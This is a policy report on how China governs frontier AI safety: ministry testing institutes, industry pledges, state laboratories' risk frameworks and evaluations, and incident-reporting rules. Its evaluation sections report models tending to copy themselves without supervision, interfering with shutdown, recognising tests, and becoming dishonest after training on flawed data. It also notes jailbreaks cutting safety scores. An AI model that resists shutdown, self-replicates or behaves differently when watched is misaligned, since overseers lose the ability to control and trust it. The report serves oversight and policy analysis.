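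In July 2026 another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building its own benchmark. According to Chen, it told prospective partners that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to help with compliance. The notice appeared on a Monday, and applications were due on Tuesday. If that was the next day, the centre had presumably lined up most of its partners already.

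The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, within six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The CAC's filing standard, GB/T 45654-2025, also contains 31 risks in five groups, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The centre seems to be building a tool that companies can use to prepare for filing. If the benchmark uses the same list, it does not explicitly score help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control.

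Its methods are more promising than the list. They include stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software sends a model huge numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail. Testers will also try jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A terrorist seeking help with a pathogen would try jailbreaks too, so a team with these tools could add weapons questions to its existing tests.

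The benchmark covers large generative models in general, and the centre did not announce a list of models that had to take part. *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (2026), a report from the state-run Securities Times, describes the project as a joint effort for which the centre was recruiting organisations. No published rule requires a developer to submit a model or a regulator to act on a bad result. A low score could embarrass a company or deter a large customer, but the company could still release the model.

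Meanwhile, CAICT has continued its own series, so two institutes under the same ministry now offer safety benchmarks for large models. Competition may improve the tests, but it may also let developers choose the one their model is more likely to pass.

### The AI Safety Commitments

MIIT's network has also asked companies for promises. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with CAICT. According to Concordia AI, they included the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the speech technology company iFlytek. The firms agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and specifically to:

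- pay for dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, including by red teaming
- protect data better
- secure the software and hardware their AI runs on
- become more transparent and make outside oversight possible
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

The alliance cannot punish a company that breaks its commitments, but CAICT did ask signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as references.

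A more serious weakness is that the AIIA text contains little guidance on when to stop. A developer could red-team its model thoroughly, discover that it gave real help with a biological weapon, and release it anyway without clearly breaking a promise. Three Chinese firms have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, which put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks.

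The public evidence on whether companies have kept their commitments is discouraging but indirect. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review (2026) reports, in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, that only 31 of them had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. At least five of the nine developers had signed the commitments: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI).

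These figures don't prove that the signatories broke their promises, because many of the releases predate December 2024, the commitments did not clearly require a published result for every model, and a company may test in private. But the signatories also pledged transparency, and outsiders have very little evidence for checking whether they kept their pledge on testing. A breakdown by signatory for 2025 and 2026 would be a much fairer measure of compliance.

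### Where MIIT and the CAC overlap

Standards for AI agents show the overlap most clearly. On the CAC's side, TC260 included agent safety in its January 2025 draft plan, which listed 24 current and future standards. Two months later, MIIT's new committee included the safety of agent applications in its own plan. Both committees also planned work on assessing or classifying risks. TC260 writes national standards, while MIIT's committee writes industry standards, which under Chinese law are meant to fill gaps in the national ones.

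In practice, the gap is hard to locate. Suppose a company sells an agent that books travel for office workers. The CAC would be interested in it as a generative AI service, and MIIT as business software. The company's engineers could face two overlapping lists of tests for the agent's permissions and tool use. They would probably prioritize TC260's list, because the CAC can tie TC260's standards to filing.

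The overlap extends beyond agents to safety frameworks. In its sycophancy test, CAICT referred to a 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety in industry and information technology. On the CAC's side, TC260 released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework two months before CAICT published its results. The two frameworks could be compatible, since the first is for evaluating products and the second is a broad catalogue of risks. But having both makes it easier for each side to assume that the other is dealing with risks that fall between them.

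The same institutes work for both sides, however, which complicates the rivalry. CESI staff run TC260's secretariat, and a CAICT expert is a vice-chair of its AI safety group. The institutes' staff can resolve contradictions between drafts long before the drafts reach a minister, but they cannot decide which ministry should stop a dangerous model.

### Whether a promoter can be a safety authority

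MIIT's main job is to help the AI industry grow. It was the lead author of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which eight agencies issued together. Even its standards work has a commercial purpose. The stated goal of a 2024 guide to AI standards is "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" (CSET translation). The guide set a target of more than 50 new standards by 2026, with over 1,000 companies promoting and applying them.

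The institutes and the alliance share this purpose. When MIIT held a contest for AI innovation projects in 2025, applicants registered through a CAICT website, according to the ministry's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025). The AIIA asks developers for safety promises, but it has also helped to choose which companies get public money, as Luong and Arnold found in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021). The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition, a deep learning company, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million in research subsidies and 20 million in investment from a state-backed fund.

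There is still a good case for giving MIIT's institutes a large role in frontier safety. Their engineers understand networks and software, and companies already bring them models to test. Developers may also speak more openly to an institute that has helped them than to an internet regulator that can refuse their filing. CAICT got 17 competitors, including most of the leading developers, to sign one set of promises, and then asked them for details. A new agency with no industry contacts might need years to do as much.

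Those advantages make the institutes good testers, but they do little to help the ministry with the hard decision of what to do when a test goes badly. Suppose CAICT found, a month before the planned release of the best Chinese model, that the model could attack power grids by itself. MIIT would have to weigh a danger that had never materialised against a product it had spent years encouraging. It could make the right choice, but its officials would be acting against the aims by which their superiors judge them.

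China has had trouble with this arrangement before, when its Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and regulated their safety. In 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Two years later the government abolished the ministry and gave its commercial and regulatory work to separate bodies, although debt and corruption were also reasons for the change. MIIT's conflict of interest is milder because it does not own the AI developers, but its success still depends on theirs.

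A better arrangement would leave the testers where they are but have them report dangerous findings directly to the CAC, which can already delay a public service. CAICT or the new benchmark's centre could examine the strongest models before release. MIIT could object to the findings, but it could not quietly suppress them. This would require a duty to report, protection for testers who report unwelcome results, and funding that does not come from the companies under test. It would also require tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control, which MIIT's institutes do not yet regularly include in their published work.

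## State-backed laboratories that test for frontier risks

Publicly funded research laboratories run the most thorough Chinese tests for autonomous hacking, loss of control and help with weapons. MIIT's institutes seldom publish results on these subjects. The most important of the laboratories is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published two large rounds of results since July 2025, covering American and Chinese models, and helped write a detailed method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. But it has no power over developers, and every model in those two rounds was already available to the public.

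### Three laboratories and their backers

| Laboratory | Public backing | Head | Main work on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai's city government | Zhou Bowen, director and chief scientist | Tests of frontier models, a risk framework, benchmarks |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology | Wang Zhongyuan, who became president in 2024 | Conferences and dialogues with foreign scientists, some technical research |
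| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing's city authorities, with staff from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi, dean | A frontier risk benchmark, research on safeguards |

The Shanghai laboratory and BAAI are what officials call "new-type research institutions" (新型研发机构). They take public money but have more freedom over hiring and projects than an ordinary state institute, so they are less closely tied to the ministries than CAICT is. No regulator publicly supervises their safety tests, and it is unclear how much of their money goes to testing. Both belong to CnAISDA.

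According to IAPS, the Shanghai laboratory mainly exists to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, so it has a milder version of MIIT's conflict of interest. Although safety is not its stated focus, it has worked on dangerous capabilities for longer than most. It built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

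Zhou Bowen also has good access to officials. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two would show. A year later Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre for innovation at the NDRC, praised it as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. Zhou now also chairs TC260's AI safety group, so the laboratory's results can reach the people who write standards even without a formal channel.

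BAAI develops advanced models itself. Two of its senior figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have expressed concern about extreme risks, but IAPS judged that BAAI's most significant contribution to safety was probably international cooperation. BAAI has held safety forums at its annual conference and helped to run the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists draft joint warnings. It has not published a series of dangerous-capability evaluations comparable to Shanghai's.

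The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is the only one of the three that specialises in safety. In February 2026 its researchers published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for frontier risks that they present as a framework for governance as well as evaluation. Of the 21 people who wrote it, 18 also list an affiliation with a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The institute in Beijing therefore looks more like an extension of Zeng Yi's existing research group than a large new testing centre. It has also worked on keeping a model's safeguards in place when someone trains it further, which is the main technical problem with open-weight models.

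Zeng also has a channel to officials. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led organisation with close ties to the CAC, runs its AI safety programme with his institute. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting where its committee and more than 50 experts discussed a planned report on frontier AI risk. This access doesn't give the institute the right to examine anyone's model.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

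Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise rather than a state body. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia's newsletter, and Concordia is describing its own work when it writes about the framework.

The framework is a voluntary guide for companies that develop general-purpose models. Its six stages are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing a model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and organising oversight. The four broad groups of risk are misuse, accidents, loss of control and harm to society as a whole.

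A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as a model enabling a biological attack. A yellow line is an early warning. To turn a general fear into something they can test, the developers of the framework break each threat into three parts:

- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and what oversight it has
- the threat source, which could be a malicious user, an operator's mistake or the model itself
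- the enabling capability, meaning what the model has to be able to do for the harm to happen

Suppose a small group of amateurs is trying to grow a dangerous virus. The group is the threat source, and the environment might be a chatbot with weak filters. Amateurs can already find published instructions but often can't tell why an experiment has failed, so the enabling capability is finding mistakes in laboratory work. Testers can measure that by giving a model protocols with errors in them. A model that does well enough crosses the yellow line, because it has an ability that the threat scenario requires. Deciding whether it has also crossed the red line takes more judgement, because that depends on who can use the model and what other obstacles they face.

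The results place each model in a zone, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the framework, sets out what should follow:

| Zone | Meaning | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is manageable | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it |
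| Red | The risk is intolerable | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls |

The red zone can apply to development as well as release, and the CAC's filing system has no equivalent. If developers followed the framework, they would stop work on a dangerous model while it was still in the laboratory.

A second version appeared in July 2026, with specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Like most safety frameworks, it has many safeguards that assume the developer still controls the model. For a model in the yellow zone, the developer is supposed to check users' identities, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor where customers deploy it, but none of these measures work once people have downloaded the weights.

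Concordia AI therefore wrote a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), with the developer Z.AI in November 2026. It recommends that testers assume the worst about what others will do to an open model, try retraining it for harmful purposes, and judge it by what a well-resourced group could get out of it. A capability that would be tolerable behind a company's own interface can then be unacceptable in an open-weight model.

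The companion adds a fourth factor, society's resilience. For example, a country where DNA suppliers screen every order can tolerate a more capable biology model than one where they don't. This is sensible but hard to apply to open-weight models, which people in both countries can download. A developer would need to set its threshold by the country with the weakest defences, though Tse and colleagues do not say so.

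In the yellow zone, they would allow the developer to release the model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or host the model itself while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If it discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, it has to rely on others, such as the websites that host copies.

They left loss of control out of the list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence for including it, but they promise to add it if evidence appears. Leaving it out is debatable, because if a model starts behaving dangerously, its developer can switch off a hosted service but not thousands of private copies.

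### Results from the first round of tests

For the July 2025 report, the Shanghai laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles, and going from a software flaw to a working attack without help | No model crossed the yellow line |
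| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, and knowing or sharing hazardous information | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and hiding abilities during a test | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
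| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue a developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because the danger depends on how agents interact in society, and testing one model's abilities cannot show this.

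No model reached the red zone, but in biology and chemistry the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. It did not know how much these models would help someone make a weapon, and thought it would need more detailed threat modelling to be more certain. It also found that newer models tended to have worse safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

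The testers also measured general ability, which helps explain some of the green results. On a 2024 mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 86.7 per cent, the same as OpenAI's o4-mini. But on GAIA, a set of practical tasks that require planning and tool use, R1 scored 50.3 per cent and o4-mini 61.2 per cent. None of the other Chinese models reached 35 per cent. Large cyberattacks and self-replication both require a model to carry out long tasks, so Chinese models may have looked safe in 2025 partly because they were still poor agents, a kind of safety that disappears as models improve.

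A later study from the same laboratory, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, gives more cause for concern about self-replication. The researchers put 21 models in situations where making a copy would be useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in computing resources. They then checked whether each model decided to replicate, whether it succeeded and whether the copy served its purpose. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The two findings are compatible, because a model may be inclined to copy itself without being good at it. But a zone based mainly on ability might not reflect that inclination until the model is capable enough to act on it.

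### The February 2026 update

The laboratory's next edition covered 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas. Their summary describes particular weaknesses instead of sorting the models into zones:

- **Cyber offence.** Models quickly solved easy and medium hacking puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complicated reverse engineering. They often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. The testers also expanded their more realistic attack exercises to 32 environments.
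- **Persuasion.** Recent reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier ones. A new training method reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62 per cent without making the models less capable.
- **Deception.** When between 1 and 5 per cent of the training data was flawed, a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects.
- **Uncontrolled AI research.** Agents that build up their own memory and tools can pick up unsafe habits. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.
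- **Self-replication.** Some models behaved dangerously when the testers limited their resources or threatened to terminate them.

The finding on deception matters especially for Chinese developers because so many companies retrain one another's open models. A company could accidentally make a model less honest by retraining it on a small amount of bad data, and the original developer would never know. CAC engineers want official security checks for contaminated training data, which would help with this problem even though they are not tests for loss of control.

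This edition does not cover biology, chemistry or collusion. It is disappointing that the laboratory did not update its biology and chemistry results, because its earlier conclusions were weakest there. It may have had good reasons, since testing these areas properly requires specialists and secure facilities, and publishing detailed results can be risky. But the edition has no newer findings on whether a Chinese model can help with a pathogen.

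The results also go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues included models available up to 31 January 2026 and cited an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. If that pace held, the length had more than doubled by December. The update included Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7, but none from DeepSeek. By the summer, Moonshot and Z.AI had both released much stronger successors.

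### Access to companies' models

All eight Chinese models in the 2025 round were open-weight, as were six of the eight in 2026. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao, were commercial products that any customer could pay to use. The laboratory therefore did not need special permission from a developer to test the models in either round.

Open weights are in some ways better for a tester than special permission. The laboratory can run the model on its own computers, remove its safeguards, retrain it and examine its internals, which outsiders usually cannot do with an American company's closed model. However, the laboratory can only start these tests once the weights are available to everyone.

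Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have sometimes tested models before release. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet under voluntary agreements with the companies. They could not have blocked either model, but the developers learned about problems in time to fix them. No Chinese state laboratory has published a comparable test of an unreleased model. The laboratories may run such tests privately, especially since they know the developers well, but outsiders cannot check how thorough those tests are.

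The clearest Chinese case of testing before full release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk that people would use the model for harm as well as good. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is a good precedent for other developers of open models, but the company chose the partners, set the timetable, and was free to skip the process.

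DeepSeek has instead paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the company's model for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance, whatever the outcome, and could not revise or veto the findings.

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help users fix failed laboratory work. It also interfered with attempts to shut it down in some tests, although far less often with extra guardrails.

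The guardrails made a large difference throughout. When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, with the largest gain in biology. However, they are not part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them, and it broke safety rules much more often that way. The CAC can already control the company's own service, which is the safer version.

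The evaluation warrants some caution. The model often seemed to recognise certain tests as tests, including those on resisting shutdown, so it may behave differently in real use, as Concordia AI acknowledged. The evaluators also used the model only through an interface and did not examine its weights. Concordia AI's framework with Z.AI, from the same month, lists deliberate retraining for harm as a necessary step before releasing an open-weight model, so the evaluation was incomplete by that standard.

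The evaluation also came late. DeepSeek usually puts a date in its model names, and "0813" probably means 13 August, more than three months before the evaluation appeared. DeepSeek may have seen results earlier, but the public had no independent assessment in the meantime.

Some Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in October 2025 that none had fulfilled them and that compliance was patchy worldwide. Z.AI, which signed in 2024 as Zhipu, has come closer to fulfilling them by helping to write a framework with thresholds. But neither that framework nor the Seoul commitments require a company to submit its next model to a state laboratory.

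Forcing companies to submit unreleased models for testing would not solve everything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the measurement of AI risks as an immature science, in China and everywhere else. A regulator that made a poor test compulsory could approve a dangerous model with more confidence than before. This risk is a stronger reason to improve the tests on models people can already download than to leave unreleased models untested, because testers would learn a great deal from the unreleased ones.

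### When a model crosses a line

Suppose a Chinese start-up publishes the weights of a new model in March, and by May testers at Shanghai AI Laboratory find that, after some retraining, the model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. They repeat the tests and conclude that the model has crossed the yellow line for biology.

A laboratory that found a dangerous capability in a model would probably tell the developer first, and no published rule requires it to tell anyone else. Since 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their network products to MIIT within two days. But dangerous knowledge of virology in a model is not a security flaw of that kind, and the duty to report falls on the company that makes the product, not on a laboratory that tests it.

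TC260's September 2025 practice guide on AI emergencies would not help much either. Under the guide, according to Concordia AI, companies notify regulators of significant incidents, which can involve harmful content, data or cyberattacks. That reporting system does not clearly apply in this example, because the testers have found a danger before it causes an incident.

The developer could add filters to its own chatbot and take down its copy of the weights. The CAC could pressure it to do both, and could also pressure Chinese websites that host the model. But the framework's yellow-zone instruction to control who uses the model would come two months too late for copies people had already downloaded.

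If a developer gives the laboratory its model a month before release and the result is red, the developer should suspend the release under the framework, but the framework is voluntary. The company's own ethics committee could suspend the project if its members were willing. The CAC could refuse to approve a public chatbot, though perhaps it could not stop the company from uploading the weights. It would also have to learn of the result first, and the published filing procedure does not require the company to submit such results.

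A red result would probably reach somebody powerful. Zhou Bowen knows officials at several agencies, and the head of a state-backed laboratory would take a serious personal risk by keeping quiet about a model that could help start an epidemic. Once a senior leader knew, the Party could stop the release within hours. This is the best argument that China needs no formal rule, and it may be right when the risk of catastrophe is obvious.

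It works less well for uncertain bad results, which testers are more likely to get. For example, a model might cross a yellow line on two tests out of three, while the biologists disagree about how much that matters and the developer has a rival launching next week. A director would think hard before calling a minister about that. With a duty to report, the director wouldn't have to decide whether the result was alarming enough to risk annoying a national champion.

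Concordia AI, which is outside the state system, announced in *AI Safety in China* in August 2026 that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had passed a key threshold. It can publish such a finding and warn the developers, but it cannot compel them to act. A state-backed laboratory with the same finding would have better connections but, under the published rules, no more power to stop the model.

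## Who is told and who acts when an AI incident happens

China handles AI incidents mostly through its rules for cybersecurity and disasters, and most of the duties in those rules begin once something has broken. A hospital whose network fails, for example, may have as little as one hour to tell the authorities, whether a hacker, a power cut or an AI agent caused the failure. But there is no published deadline for a laboratory to report that a model can help someone grow a virus.

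### AI in the National Emergency Response Plan

The National Emergency Response Plan is the broadest of these rules. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it in February 2025 to replace the 2005 version. It sets out how the leadership handles the most serious emergencies and guides the response to smaller ones.

AI appears in the plan once, in a passage on monitoring. Local governments and the relevant departments have to improve "comprehensive monitoring" (综合监测) of a long list of subjects, including the weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, crop pests, food safety, unusual movements in finance and, last, "artificial intelligence security" (人工智能安全). The plan does not specify which AI dangers to monitor or which department should do it. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a city that tracked only deepfakes could reasonably claim to comply.

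The plan broadly follows the four phases of the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in June 2024:

| Phase | What happens in general | What the plan adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Local governments survey and register sources of danger | Nothing specific |
| Monitoring and warning | Departments look for early signs of trouble, and governments issue warnings in four colours, up to red | AI is on the monitoring list |
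| Response and rescue | Agencies contain the emergency and help the people affected | Nothing specific |
| Recovery | Officials repair the damage and investigate the causes | Nothing specific |

The plan also names lead agencies for several kinds of emergency. The police ministry coordinates the response to crime and terrorism, the National Health Commission handles health emergencies, and the Ministry of Emergency Management covers industrial accidents and natural disasters. The CAC, which the plan lists under its Party name, coordinates the response to incidents involving cybersecurity, network data and information security. The plan does not name a lead agency for AI.

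Under this system, the lead agency depends on the type of harm, not its cause. The CAC is the natural default because most AI incidents would involve a network, but if someone used a model to make a pathogen, the health commission would lead. It is suited to treating patients, who need the same care whoever designed the disease, but its job does not include stopping the model from helping others make pathogens.

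Command would also start locally. When an emergency looks major or worse, the province where it began normally takes charge, so Zhejiang would at first lead the response to a runaway model at a company in Hangzhou. If the model spread to servers in other provinces, the provinces would have to work together or hand command to the level above. The leadership can also set up a national headquarters. The most useful provision for a catastrophe is probably an instruction to raise the response level decisively for unlikely but very dangerous extreme events. Officials could apply it to an out-of-control AI system without waiting for an AI-specific plan.

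Xinhua published only the plan's "main contents", and separate plans for each field set out the agencies' detailed duties. One of those plans could make an agency responsible for AI without the public knowing. But gov.cn's June 2026 summary of a later national plan for emergency management does not mention AI among the plan's five core tasks, which include controlling risks at source and preparing for major disasters.

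### Reporting a cybersecurity incident

The CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, are much more specific. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the main duties to report come from earlier laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The measures add incident grades, reporting deadlines and details of where to send reports.

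The incident-reporting measures apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including foreign companies. An incident is an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and applications in it, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be a person, an attack, a vulnerability, faulty software or hardware, or a natural event. An AI agent's mistake would easily fit this definition. Fraud against individuals generally would not, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), so a chatbot that defrauded people one at a time might never trigger a report.

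There are four grades. The lowest, "general", covers everything below the thresholds for the other three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates the full list, and an incident reaches a grade by meeting any one of its thresholds. These are the most relevant:

| Effect | Significant | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical infrastructure system stops completely | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
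| Its main functions stop | Over 30 minutes | Over 3 hours | Over 24 hours |
| People whose power, water, medical care or other daily needs suffer | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Views of illegal content on a hacked official or news website | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

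Translations of the reporting rules differ on one threshold and several grade names. For the number of people whose daily life is disrupted, Morgan Lewis gives 10 million for both the "major" grade and the top grade. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) gives 1 million for the "major" grade, which fits the thresholds for the grades above and below. DLA Piper (2025) uses "major" for the lowest reportable grade, which other translators call "significant" or "relatively large".

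None of the numerical thresholds counts deaths or injuries. A hacked official website reaches the "significant" grade once 10,000 people have viewed illegal content on it, but a network failure that kills five patients does not reach that grade because of the deaths alone. Each grade also has a general clause for other serious threats to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. Officials could apply this clause to deaths, but that requires judgement, and the operator makes the first assessment.

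Operators have to report incidents in the top three grades. A question-and-answer sheet from the CAC (2025) explains who reports to whom:

| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline | Next step if the incident is major or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The department that protects that sector, and the police | 1 hour | The department tells the CAC and the police ministry within 30 minutes |
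| Central Party and state bodies and their direct affiliates | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour, and informs other departments in the province |

In the most serious cases, the CAC should therefore know within an hour and a half, three hours or five hours. Operators must also follow any reporting rules for their own sector. MIIT, for example, has a separate emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology, with its own four grades and leading group. Anyone who suspects a crime must report it to the police.

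The CAC runs a hotline, 12387, and a website for these reports. Yang points out that the website offers only the top three grades, which suggests that operators need not report general incidents, but the measures do not clearly exempt such incidents. The official form, in Yang's translation, has questions about the type of incident, its effects and its cause, but no separate question about AI. An operator could write that an agent caused the failure, but if it wrote "software fault", officials counting AI incidents would miss it.

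Under the measures, operators face heavier penalties if a late or false report leads to serious harm, and officials can reduce or waive penalties for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. In CBL Translations' translation of the measures, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, government agencies that mishandle reports are also liable. No comparable rule makes an official answer for failing to pass on a warning about catastrophic AI risk.

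### TC260's guide for AI services

In September 2025 TC260 adapted this system to generative AI in an emergency response guide. It applies to companies that provide AI services and to the departments that respond to incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. It has ten categories of incident, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. Concordia AI describes three broad types:

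- content incidents, in which a model produces illegal or harmful material
- data incidents, such as leaks, tampering or poisoned training data
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service

A chatbot that teaches someone to hack counts as a content incident. This classification is a sensible way to make a company notice the problem, but it defines the harm as the chatbot's answer. Responders might delete the conversation and block similar questions without asking how capable the model was at hacking.

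The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity, based on the importance of the service and its data, the business loss and the harm to society. Concordia AI gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2. Companies should notify regulators immediately of incidents at Levels 1 to 3, and can report Level 4 incidents routinely. If an incident also damages a network, the CAC's measures specify which regulator to notify. For other incidents, it is most likely the CAC, since the guide is meant to help carry out the CAC's rules on generative AI.

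The technical advice would help in a serious accident. A company that had practised shutting down a chatbot for political reasons, for example, would more quickly shut down one that was attacking a power grid. Under the advice, companies should form a response team, hold drills, and monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters with automatic alerts. If something goes wrong, they can suspend the service or retrain the model.

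However, the guide is voluntary. TC260's secretariat describes such guides as technical documents that spread knowledge and offer practical guidance, in the preface to a January 2026 draft in the same series. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats this guide mainly as a tool for controlling content, and Concordia AI found that it refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and never to loss of control. TC260's Framework, updated the same month this guide was released, called for preventing loss of control, so TC260 probably chose to limit the guide to what companies could already handle.

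### Complaints and software flaws

Members of the public have a separate channel. In June 2026 the CAC's reporting centre opened a section for complaints about AI, as part of its campaign against the misuse of AI applications. People can use the hotline 12377, which differs by one digit from the hotline for cybersecurity incidents, as well as a website, an app and social media. MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026) mentions deepfakes and unsafe training data among the targets. The full list has 14 categories, according to GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026):

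| Complaints about AI services | Complaints about content and use |
|---|---|
| Failing to file or register a model | Distorting classic works or producing "digital trash" |
| Weak platform security and filtering | Spreading false information |
| Unsafe training data | Impersonating people |
| Poisoned data | Producing violent or vulgar material |
| Missing labels on AI-made content | Harming minors |
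| Using AI for illegal activities | Running fake accounts to manipulate discussion |
| Poor security management of open-source models | Other violations by AI products and services |

A researcher who found that an open-weight model would help someone make a nerve agent could file a complaint under the category for open-source models or the one for illegal activities. But the notice sets no deadline for a reply and no procedure for passing technical complaints to people who can test a model. The centre may also receive thousands of complaints about fake celebrities for every one about weapons.

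Reports of software flaws go instead to the operators of China's several national vulnerability databases, who also warn users. MIIT runs one database, CNCERT/CC runs another, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers link to the MSS, runs a third. These bodies also deal with AI, as they did when the agent OpenClaw spread in early 2026. In February, MIIT warned through its database that the agent had "blurred trust boundaries" and could take unauthorised actions if someone misled it, configured it badly or took it over. In March, CNCERT/CC warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data.

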